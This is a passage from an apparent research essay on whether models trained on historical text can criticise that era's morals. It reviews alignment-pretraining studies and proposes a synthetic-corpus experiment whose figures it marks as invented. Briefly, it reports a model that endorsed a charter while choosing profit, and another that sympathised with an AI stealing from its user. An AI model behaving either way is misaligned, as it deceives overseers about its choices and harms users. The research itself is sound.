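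*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to models that use facts from earlier training data to explain new observations. It also reviews experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that other training examples had confirmed than from sources they had contradicted. In principle, a period-trained model could come to rely more on a dissenter whose predictions later documents confirmed. But this would help only with factual claims, because no later event in the corpus can directly confirm a moral judgment.

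### Adding values to the training text

The studies above concern facts or mathematics. Several recent studies changed the values expressed in a corpus and measured the effect on the model's choices. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most discussion of AI from one corpus and added documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly to others, where these documents made up about 1 percent of the text. The models then acted as an AI assistant and chose between a good and a harmful action.

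| Change to the corpus | Harmful choices on questions covered by added documents | Harmful choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples also had an effect on questions that the researchers had not used to write them, and the effect persisted after identical post-training. When prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the unchanged corpus.

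A small share of a corpus can greatly change a model's choices if the text is about the right subject. Even a little temporal leakage is therefore a concern. The result is weaker evidence that a few dissenting pamphlets could help a period-trained model, because Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 good examples for each question, and their training text described the right behaviour many times. A period-trained model that repeated a view from its corpus would earn only the dissent grade.

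In a much smaller intervention, described in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. It scored 76.8 percent on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40.4 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The comparison is uneven, because the first model was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two models scored almost the same.

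Documents about animals also made Llama more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. Llama may have extended a principle to a new group, or the documents may have made it more likely to express values it had already learned from the many modern texts about human welfare in its training data. Repeating the experiment on a model trained on historical text would help to distinguish these explanations.

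Timing and scale seem to matter too. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short moral reflections into about 10 percent of training documents, either throughout pretraining or only near its end. One of their measures was how often a model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. Inserting reflections throughout pretraining did better than inserting them only near the end, by about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and by 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

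An experiment on small models alone would have missed most of that benefit. However, the larger model had more parameters and more text, so the study can't separate a capacity limit from a data limit. The benefit also depended on post-training that matched the reflections, so a model can learn values in pretraining and still fail to express them as an assistant. Tice and colleagues were more optimistic about late changes. They found that adding their documents in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

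*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts. The added text made the models more toxic by default. But when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to reduce toxicity, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text ended up less toxic than those trained on none. A model may need to learn what prejudice looks like before anyone can steer it away from prejudice. Deleting a period's bigotry from its corpus might therefore make a model milder without making it better at criticising the period.

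Even for simple facts, changing the corpus does not give complete control over what a model learns. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents relevant to a fact generally helped models learn it, and removing them generally hindered this. But some models failed to learn a fact despite the extra documents, and some learned it after the researchers had removed the documents they could find. An experimenter who deletes all known criticisms of a practice should therefore check whether the model can still reproduce those criticisms.

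## Designing a synthetic corpus with planted value conflicts

Nobody seems to have trained a language model from scratch on a corpus with a deliberately planted moral contradiction. The closest published experiment, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), further trained existing models on documents about people who dispatch trading ships. The dispatchers followed a charter of seven rules in one set of documents and maximised profit in another. After training on one set, each model was then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, the model trained on the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. Replacing 2 percent of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter about as often when asked. Each set of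 documents described a single motive, so the two motives conflicted only between one stage of training and the next.

*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* planted a single moral premise in Qwen3-32B by training it on 6,903 documents reporting that advanced language models are moral persons. When asked about an AI that had stolen from its user, the model sympathised with the AI in 38 percent of answers, up from almost none before the training. Its behaviour changed little in five workplace scenarios involving conflicts between humans and AIs. A model can evidently accept a premise and still fail to apply it in unfamiliar settings.

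The rest of this section proposes an experiment that a small laboratory could run. Nobody has run it, and all the results given for it are invented.

### An island with a contradiction in its texts

The corpus would describe an invented island, Tarvane, where households keep servants called Ossels. Made-up names prevent a model from relying on facts learned about real places, and *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses them for this reason to separate reasoning from knowledge. The models should also start from random parameters, because a modern model has already been trained on many condemnations of beating servants, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment.

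| Part of the corpus | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Principle | No one may beat anyone who feels pain. |
| Principle applied to others | Weavers feel pain, so no one may beat a weaver. |
| Fact | An Ossel feels pain, as a weaver does. |
| Practice, with its excuse | The Ossel spilled the milk, and the steward was right to beat him, because the house feeds him. |
| Evidence against the excuse | The house feeds its children, and no one may beat a child. |

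From the principle and the fact, a model should infer that no one may beat an Ossel. A program would confirm that no version of this conclusion appears in the corpus.

Hand-written templates would supply about 5 percent of the text, including all the sentences about beating. The rest would be simple stories about life on Tarvane, in which people who get hurt cry out and others comfort them. These stories are essential because if "pain" occurred only in the planted sentences, replacing it everywhere with "red paint" would not change what the model could learn, and only the experimenter would see the conflict as a moral one.

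The Ossels must also appear in other two-step arguments, such as "Anyone who feels cold gets a blanket. Ossels feel cold, so Ossels get blankets." In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled up to 97 percent of single facts but answered only about 1 percent of two-step questions about people whose facts the training text had never combined. Increasing model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. If the corpus mentioned the Ossels' pain only in isolation, the model might fail for this reason alone.

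### What to vary

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Dissent share | 0, 0.1 or 1 percent |
| Excuse for beating Ossels | Always the same, or drawn at random from a list of twenty |
| Distance between principle and fact | On the same page, or in separate documents |
| Parameters | 15, 60 or 240 million |
| Text | 0.1, 0.4 or 1.6 billion tokens |
| Reasoning training | None, or training on problems without moral content |

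The dissenters would always argue that beating an Ossel wastes a day's work, and they would never mention pain. A model that objects because Ossels feel pain has therefore drawn the planted inference, rather than repeating the dissenters' argument about wasted work.

The experiment should vary the share of dissenting text at every model size, because a small model may learn nothing from rare material. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Its recall began to rise above roughly 30 percent, and larger models needed a smaller share. The dissenters' one argument takes far less capacity to store than the 320,000 biographies,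 so its threshold could be much lower, but the effect of a 0.1 percent share may still depend on model size.

An excuse that never changes is a coherent error, the kind that pretraining mostly failed to remove in Krestnikov's experiments. It may also affect how the model treats other groups. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) first trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values, then trained both on the preferences themselves. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured more pro-American political positions. An experimenter could test for a similar effect by asking about a group absent from the corpus, such as shipwrecked sailors whom a house feeds. If the model approves of beating the sailors, it has learned the excuse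 as a general rule.

The distance between the premises matters because models combine facts much more easily when the facts appear together in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts such as who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, even GPT-4o did no better than chance at naming the birthplace of someone's spouse without first identifying the spouse in writing. The models succeeded when the facts had appeared in the same document, and they usually succeeded when they wrote out that intermediate step.

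A small laboratory can't expect its models to draw the inference without writing out the steps. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent on a very simple two-step question of this kind. Each Tarvane model should therefore answer every question twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The argument should also have only two premises, because Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) that the training data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

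Reasoning training would use worked examples about boats, shelves and prices, followed by rewards for correct answers. None of the problems would mention Ossels, pain or beating.

### What to hold fixed

Wording, frequency and answer length can each produce a result that looks like a moral preference. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on biographies that contradicted each other and found that they tended to favour the more formal version. If Tarvane's principle appeared in law books and its practice in kitchen gossip, a model might favour the principle because of its style. The rank of the speakers matters too. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote documents to make a model more compassionate towards animals, appeals to trusted institutions worked especially well. Judges, physicians and cooks should therefore each express the principle and the practice in equal proportions.

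In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) built matched corpora to study how descriptions of chatbot users affect a model's trust in people. For each document, they made a blueprint that fixed the task, the user's role, the genre, the length and the outline. They then had a model write four versions that differed in the users' main motive, such as helping or exploiting others. Tarvane's corpora could share blueprints in the same way, and rotate several paraphrases of each planted sentence so that no single wording dominates.

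The principle, the fact and the practice should appear equally often, because a model may otherwise just favour the most common one. The possible answers should be single tokens, such as "right" and "wrong", since models assign higher probability to shorter answers. The program should use separate streams of random numbers for the stories and the excuses. Krestnikov used one stream for both problems and errors, so changing the kind of error also changed the problems.

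The models would need a few thousand examples to learn to answer questions, and none of these should involve Ossels or beating. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 164 examples were enough to reverse what a model had learned from 190 million tokens.

### Two control corpora

Every version of the corpus would have two controls. In the first, the physicians of Tarvane write that Ossels feel no pain, and everything else stays the same. Beating Ossels is then consistent with the island's principle. If a model trained on this control generates condemnations of the beatings as often as one trained on the main corpus, the condemnations don't come from the planted argument.

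The second control rewrites the texts about beating as texts about library books, keeping each sentence's structure and frequency. Its principle is that no one may shelve a red book upstairs. Books by Ossels are red, yet the texts approve of shelving them upstairs, with the excuse that a patron paid for them. Like the toll disputes, this control helps show whether a failure is specific to the moral subject.

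### Noticing, resolving and the direction of the resolution

To test whether the model notices a conflict, the experimenter would show it the principle, the fact and the practice and ask whether a person could accept all three. The experimenter would also record whether the model mentions the conflict unprompted, though this will probably be rare even in capable models. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed contradictory statements in texts of about 1,000 words and asked models questions about them. The models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. They still missed the large majority of contradictions when the prompt no longer told them to reply with only a name.

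To test whether the model has resolved the conflict, the experimenter would ask it three questions in separate conversations and compare the answers.

| May anyone beat someone who feels pain? | Do Ossels feel pain? | May a steward beat an Ossel? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The conflict remains |
| No | Yes | No | The model has dropped the practice |
| Sometimes | Yes | Yes | It has dropped or narrowed the principle |
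| No | No | Yes | It has denied the fact |

The last three patterns are equally consistent, but only one of them condemns the beating. Suppose reasoning training raises the share of consistent patterns from 10 to 60 percent, and a third of these condemn the beating. The model then condemns the beating 20 percent of the time. In another 40 percent of cases, it becomes consistent by defending its era better. An experimenter who measured only consistency would report a large moral improvement.

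A model trained on the corpus may keep whichever statement is most common. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly gave the majority's answer more often than it appeared in the training data. When they reasoned first, their answers roughly matched the training proportions. This result gives little reason to expect that reasoning would favour a principle over an equally common practice.

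In a reversed corpus, the texts would state that stewards must beat anyone who is idle, record that old people are idle, and describe sparing them as right. A model that always followed the general principle over the approved practice would use the same reasoning to condemn the beating of Ossels in the original corpus and to recommend beating old people in the reversed one. The good result in the original corpus would depend on the experimenter having planted a humane principle and a cruel practice.

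The experimenter can also test whether the model resolves the conflict by giving up whichever belief requires fewer other revisions. In one version of the corpus, a dozen other rules would depend on the principle about pain, and in another, a dozen customs would depend on beating Ossels. If the model rejects the practice in the first version and the principle in the second, it is keeping the larger set of beliefs. Training on historical text might then lead to moral improvement only where more of a period's rules and customs depended on its principles than on the practice that violated them.

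Besides asking the model for its opinions, the experimenter should have it play a steward and decide what to do about the spilled milk, because a model's stated opinions may not match its choices. Baines and colleagues' model endorsed the charter but chose profit.

### What each explanation predicts

The percentages in this table are invented. They show how often a model rejects the beating on the grounds that Ossels feel pain, when the corpus contains no dissent. The starting model has 60 million parameters and is trained on 0.4 billion tokens of text.

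| Main limit | Starting model | Four times the parameters | Four times the text | Reasoning training | All three changes | Library copy, all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 3 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 62 | 91 |
| Data | 3 | 4 | 28 | 5 | 60 | 90 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 4 | 4 | 41 | 66 | 92 |
| Structural ceiling | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 91 |

The last row would be strong evidence of a ceiling because the models solve the library problem and still approve of the beating. Missing information could not explain the ceiling, because the experimenter put both premises in the corpus. If the model could write a speech against the beating based on the Ossels' pain, the cause would be its disposition. Even so, the result would apply only to models of up to 240 million parameters.

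The direction of the answers would also be evidence. If imitation causes a ceiling, reasoning training might still make the model more consistent, but mostly by limiting the principle to people the house does not feed. That limit would be harder to learn if the excuses were chosen at random, because the corpus would contain no single exception.

Conditions with dissent give a second test. Every template about beating Ossels takes a side, so a model that imitated the corpus perfectly would condemn the practice at the same rate as the corpus, in 0.1 or 1 percent of its answers depending on the condition. If capacity is the limit, small models would fall below this rate and larger ones would reach it. A model would count as going beyond the corpus only if it condemned the practice clearly more often than the corpus does and gave pain as the reason.

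As with the marriage rule, stating the premises in the prompt helps to separate a data limit from a reasoning limit. If a model never learned that Ossels feel pain, the premises should help it more than they would help a model that reasons poorly.

### How many runs, and what they would cost

Two models trained on the same text can differ greatly because of their seed, the number that sets their random starting parameters and often the order of the data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models that differed only in their seed and whose final pretraining losses were all within 5 percent of each other. After fine-tuning on a new task about the geometry of cities, the models' accuracy on unfamiliar combinations ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and only 15 models exceeded 30 percent. Accuracy on familiar combinations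 did not distinguish those 15 from the rest.

If drawing the planted inference were equally rare, an experimenter who trained four models would have about an 80 percent chance of seeing all four fail. They would need to train about 54 models for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Four failures could therefore easily be bad luck rather than evidence of a ceiling.

Other work suggests that the problem varies with size and with the behaviour measured. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 additional models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training was mostly consistent, with some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.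 Rare words were the least stable, which is worrying for an experiment on rare dissent. The small Tarvane models should therefore have the most seeds, perhaps 50 for each condition, with 10 for the two larger sizes. The report should list the result for every seed, because an average of 5 percent could mean that one model in twenty scored 100 percent and the others scored zero.

Three dissent shares, two kinds of excuse and two distances make 12 designs. With two controls for each design, there are 36 corpora. Each corpus requires nine training runs, one for each combination of model size and amount of text. By the usual approximation of 6ND operations per run, the nine runs take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations in total, or about 11 hours on a rented processor averaging 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten seeds for every corpus would take about 4,000 hours, and the extra seeds for the smallest models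 about 750 more. At an assumed $3 an hour, the total cost is roughly $14,000, excluding reasoning training and evaluation.

Small models often use processors inefficiently, so the true cost could be several times higher. A laboratory with less money could begin with a single design that has no dissent and one excuse, and train it with both controls for about $1,200. This many repetitions would be much harder to afford with real text. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the order of the text stayed the same.

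### Contamination by the generator

A modern language model would probably have to write the background stories, and it could introduce modern values. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) describes three million moral fables made by giving a model different combinations of characters, settings and other elements. The method suits Tarvane, but a model asked for a story about servants may add a master who learns to treat them gently. The stories should therefore leave out Ossels, and a program should reject any that discuss beating, punishment or equality.

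Values can also pass between models through text that never mentions them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier experiments found that one model could pass on a trait, such as a love of owls, through lists of numbers, provided both models had started from the same base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports no such effect between models with different origins. Tarvane's models start from random parameters, so by this account they would be safe, but Liu and colleagues found that Llama models passed on their value preferences through training text that contained no opinion questions, even though two of the three student models came from other families.

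The simplest check is to train some models on the stories alone, then give them the principle, the fact and the practice in a prompt. If they usually reject the beating, and models trained on stories from a different generator don't, the first generator probably supplied the moral direction. Using two generators throughout would double the work of generating stories but not the compute needed to train each model.

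### How far Tarvane can stand for 1930

Success in Tarvane would be more informative than failure. If models trained only to predict text learned to reject the beating for the planted reason, and the controls ruled out contamination, this would show that a model trained by imitation can sometimes go beyond its corpus. Failure, however, could come from the artificial setting. Balesni and colleagues' models could not directly combine two invented facts learned in separate documents, but they often could when one fact was real and learned in pretraining. A study that used only invented facts would have made the limit look more general than it was.

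Results from small models also may not predict results from large ones. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model may learn nothing from a rare source that a larger model learns well.

Historical authors also rarely state a principle as plainly as "No one may beat anyone who feels pain". They write that a master should be merciful, that pain is sometimes good for the character, or that some people feel it less. A real corpus therefore gives a model many more ways to avoid the conflict, but also far more evidence, including diaries, trials and novels that make readers care about a servant. Tarvane's templates can't reproduce either, so they could make moral criticism look easier or harder than it is.

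A useful next step would be to add invented travellers' accounts of Tarvane to a real period corpus. The experimenter would still control every statement about Ossels, but the model would learn about pain, cruelty and mercy from real authors. If a model trained on this mixed corpus rejected the beating, and one trained on the artificial corpus did not, the period text would have supplied something that the invented stories lacked. Both models would need the same number of parameters and the same amount of training text, and the experimenter would have to check that the period authors had not already condemned the beating of servants.

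## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

Running all of these tests would probably produce mixed results. For example, a model might gain nothing from extra parameters, a little from extra text and more from training on puzzles. To reach a judgment, the investigator has to run the tests in a sensible order and estimate how probable each result would be under each explanation.

### The order of tests

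The diagnosis starts with a check for leakage, because leakage can produce the results expected under three of the four explanations. Suppose misdated serials have introduced 80 later passages condemning a practice into a corpus. A larger model may retain these passages when a small one does not, which would look like a capacity limit. If the experimenter adds more text from the same serials, the model may improve because of the new leaks, which would look like a data limit. Reasoning training could make the model repeat leaked arguments more often, which would look like a reasoning limit.

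The check has to cover every stage of training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) defines two indicators for each text, one for the pretraining data and one for the instruction data. Each is 1 if the data include the text and 0 otherwise. The model's exposure is the larger of the two, so a model is exposed to a text in its instruction data even if its pretraining data exclude it. Yakura and colleagues add that asking a model whether it knows later facts, or telling it to stay in its period, cannot establish that the cutoff has held.

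Elicitation and the matched non-moral task come next, because they need only an existing model and may show that there was no failure in the first place. When Yakura and colleagues gave talkie the opening "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", talkie continued as if the phrase meant childbirth, so they added the word "deliberately". When their sentences continued with "because", talkie restated its verdict as its reason. Replacing "because" with "The reason is that" fixed this. Someone who had kept "because" could have concluded that talkie was unable to give reasons.

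*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) examines another way to elicit moral judgments, in which a pretrained model labels examples itself. This would keep modern raters out of the process. But the method appears to work only for concepts already salient to the model, so a failure wouldn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

The experimenter should vary model size and data before training for reasoning, because the resulting grid of models shows which ones are strong enough to learn from puzzles. A laboratory that can't afford the grid could go straight to training talkie to reason. Success would be informative, but failure would be hard to diagnose because it could have too many causes.

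Synthetic corpora can check the interpretation. If a laboratory thinks it has found a ceiling in historical text, it can train models on a synthetic corpus that certainly contains the premises and see whether the same pattern appears. It can train these models at any time, since they don't depend on the other results.

### What each outcome favours

In this table, an outcome favours an explanation if it is clearly more probable under that explanation than under the other three on average. It opposes an explanation if it is clearly less probable.

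| Outcome | Capacity limit | Data limit | Reasoning limit | Structural ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism disappears after removal of later text and retraining | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| A genre prompt produces a sound new argument that direct questions did not | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Favours |
| The model fails both toll disputes and matching moral ones | Favours | Neutral | Favours | Opposes |
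| It solves toll disputes but fails the moral ones | Neutral | Neutral | Opposes | Favours |
| Criticism rises with parameters alone | Favours | Opposes | Neutral | Opposes |
| Criticism rises with text alone, at a fixed dissent share | Opposes | Favours | Opposes | Opposes |
| Criticism rises only when parameters and text grow together | Favours | Favours | Opposes | Opposes |
| Criticism stays flat over the whole grid while toll disputes improve | Opposes | Opposes | Neutral | Favours |
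| Puzzle training improves toll disputes and moral ones, beyond the controls | Opposes | Opposes | Favours | Opposes |
| Puzzle training improves only toll disputes | Neutral | Neutral | Opposes | Favours |
| Models trained on a synthetic corpus solve the non-moral copy but defend the practice at every size | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Favours |

All the marks in the leakage row are neutral because finding leakage only cancels earlier evidence. The experimenter has to discard the criticism and repeat the later tests on the clean model. The genre-prompt row favours only a ceiling of disposition, in which the model can make the argument but doesn't assert it. The experimenter must still check that post-training didn't suppress the argument. The mark for extra parameters is neutral for a reasoning limit because larger models often reason better too.

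### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. A laboratory has a model with a 1930 cutoff that never objects to dismissing married women teachers in 3,000 answers. It considers the four explanations equally likely, so each starts at 25 percent. It then gets three results:

- The model solves toll disputes but not the matching disputes about teachers.
- A model with four times the parameters, trained on the same text, still never objects.
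- A model of the original size, trained on four times the text with the same dissent share, gives a new and supported objection in 12 percent of its answers.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H after a result E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / Σ P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)

The sum runs over all four explanations. The laboratory estimated the probability of each result under each explanation before running the tests.

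| All figures invented | Capacity | Data | Reasoning | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of solving only toll disputes | 30% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of no objection with more parameters | 20% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of new objections with more text | 10% | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| Final probability, if the added text is clean | 3% | 89% | 3% | 5% |
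| Final probability, if there is a 50 percent chance of a leak | 5% | 44% | 6% | 44% |

For the data limit, the invented figures multiply to 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. The products for all four explanations add up to about 0.054, so the data limit's final probability is 0.048 / 0.054, or about 89 percent. Before the last result, a ceiling was the leading explanation at 55 percent.

Suppose there was an even chance beforehand that the added text contained later criticism. Assume that such a leak would produce objections 80 percent of the time under every explanation. The invented chance of the last result under a ceiling then rises from 2 percent to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 80, or 41 percent, which makes the data limit and the ceiling about equally likely. The objections also raise the probability of a leak from 50 to about 79 percent. If the laboratory knew there was a leak, it would have to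 ignore the last result, and the ceiling would again be the most likely explanation, at 55 percent.

The answer is also sensitive to individual guesses. If the invented 2 percent were 20 percent, the probability of a data limit would fall from 89 to about 61 percent, even with clean text. Multiplying the figures assumes that the results are independent of one another under any given explanation. This is doubtful when all three tests use the same prompts, because one badly worded question could affect every result. A laboratory should therefore ask people who disagree about the likely explanation to estimate the chances separately, then see whether their conclusions agree.

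### Results that are hard to interpret

Limits of capacity and data acting together can look like a ceiling, as in the invented grid of sizes and corpora. Suppose the invented laboratory knew only that adding parameters alone produced no more objections and that adding text alone didn't either. Starting from equal odds and using the same invented chances, it would give the ceiling a probability of 44 percent. If it also considered a combined limit, under which each of these results had a 90 percent chance, the ceiling would fall to 31 percent and the combined limit would get 29 percent. The laboratory would still need to increase parameters and text together to tell the two explanations apart.

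A larger corpus may also have a different share of dissenting text or a different mix of genres. *GPT-1964* describes a model trained on books from 1900 to 1922 and newspapers from 1900 to 1964. It has the same number of parameters as GPT-1905, and mhla lists 19,103 training steps for both. But GPT-1964 comes with a warning that it is "mostly useless" because it overtrained on newspapers and just writes in their style. Comparing the two models' moral views could measure little more than the difference between books and newspapers.

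If the dissent share has already changed, the experimenter can compare it with the model's rate of criticism. If both rise from 1 to 4 percent, for example, the model is probably copying the additional dissenters.

Reasoning training creates a different problem if it rewards something other than correct answers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that rewarding the quality of a model's moral arguments made it reach verdicts more readily and stick to them more consistently. But the model also accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy fell on MORABLES, a test of identifying the moral of a fable. The training texts were public-domain books, so using old text doesn't prevent these problems.

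A period-trained model with the same weakness could appear to criticise its era because the question hinted at the answer. To check, the experimenter can describe a teacher's dismissal twice, once from the teacher's side and once from the school board's. A model that condemns the dismissal in one version and defends it in the other is following the framing.

Even a clean success after puzzle training does not rule out a limit set by the pretraining objective, so the laboratory should report separate conclusions for pretraining alone and for pretraining followed by training with rewards.

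A model may also face a ceiling on one practice and not on another. Yakura and colleagues found that talkie took both sides on euthanasia and on the physical punishment of children, but not on most of their other items. Suppose that criticism rises with size for 14 of 20 invented practices and stays flat for six. The average would still rise, and a laboratory that looked only at the average might report that there was no ceiling. It should look for something the six have in common, such as a missing fact or a standard excuse, and then test that explanation on new practices, since a few of the 20 could stay flat by chance.

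### What the published record covers

| Test | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of facts | Some found | Some found | Some found |
| Leakage of moral values | No test | No test | No test |
| Moral views | No systematic test | No systematic test | 12 sentences, 25 samples each |
| Matched moral and non-moral disputes | No test | No test | No test |
| More parameters, same text | Smaller version exists, no moral test | No test | Smaller versions tested on other abilities |
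| More text, same dissent share | No test | No test | No test |
| Reasoning training without a modern judge | No moral test | No test | No test |

These entries cover only published results. Nobody seems to have filled any row of the outcome table for these three models, and the synthetic corpus is also untested. All four explanations predict Talkie's conventional answers, so those answers barely help to choose between them. Its apparent inconsistency about equality is weak evidence of a reasoning limit, but nobody has tested the model on matching disputes without moral content.

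A laboratory should consider known leaks when choosing which practices to test. TypewriterLM generated the claim that the International Labour Organization was established in 1919 at a conference in Washington, and Luo and colleagues have not yet traced the source. Child labour is therefore a poor subject for testing TypewriterLM, because the organisation sets standards for working conditions and the same source could contain post-war arguments about child labour.

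Existing models could fill a few gaps with little extra work. *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)* describes a smaller version of GPT-1900, with 1.68 billion parameters compared with 3.29 billion in the main one. Both are listed as trained on 22 billion tokens, so an experimenter could check that their corpora match and then ask them the same moral questions. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the size penalty is about 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.24 for the larger. Both probably lose more from their shortage of text than from their size, so if the larger model did no better, that would be only weak evidence of a ceiling on what models can learn from text.

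The stricter GPT-1900 series, also released by mhla, could help test for leaked values. If only the standard version criticised a practice, leakage would be the likely explanation. The experimenter would also have to match the two versions' further training, because the strict version's physics texts stop before 1900 and the standard version's run up to 1905.

### What a laboratory should report

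Yakura and colleagues list four things researchers should document when they use a historical model: its sources, whether any later text got past its cutoff, how they obtained its answers, and which differences their comparison doesn't control for. A diagnosis needs more detail on each.

| Report | Error that it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| The cutoff of every component, and whether it writes, judges or hides text | Modern values entered after pretraining |
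| The dissent share for each practice, in every corpus | The model copied dissenters, or had none to copy |
| Every prompt tried, with the temperature and number of samples | The wording caused the result |
| Scores on matching non-moral disputes | The model was too weak for the test |
| All model and corpus sizes, including joint increases, with results for each seed | Two limits acted together, or chance decided the result |
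| The exact rewards, and the results of the control models | The training taught the moral answer |

To claim a ceiling, the laboratory should also show that the corpus contains the premises for the criticism. It should add the criticism to a copy of the corpus and confirm that a model trained on that copy expresses it. Without this check, a flat result could mean that the prompts would fail to elicit the criticism even from a model that had learned it. The claim should name the practice, the cutoff and the version of the ceiling, and give the highest rate of criticism consistent with the samples.

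A laboratory that claims there is no ceiling needs fewer training runs but more work on the corpus. It should publish the model's full argument, the search for earlier versions of it, and the results from a model retrained without any suspect text. It should also report how often the model makes the argument and show that the model still makes it when the question favours the opposite view. If the model's criticism of one practice passes all these checks, that would refute a ceiling on that practice at that cutoff, but there could still be a ceiling on other practices.
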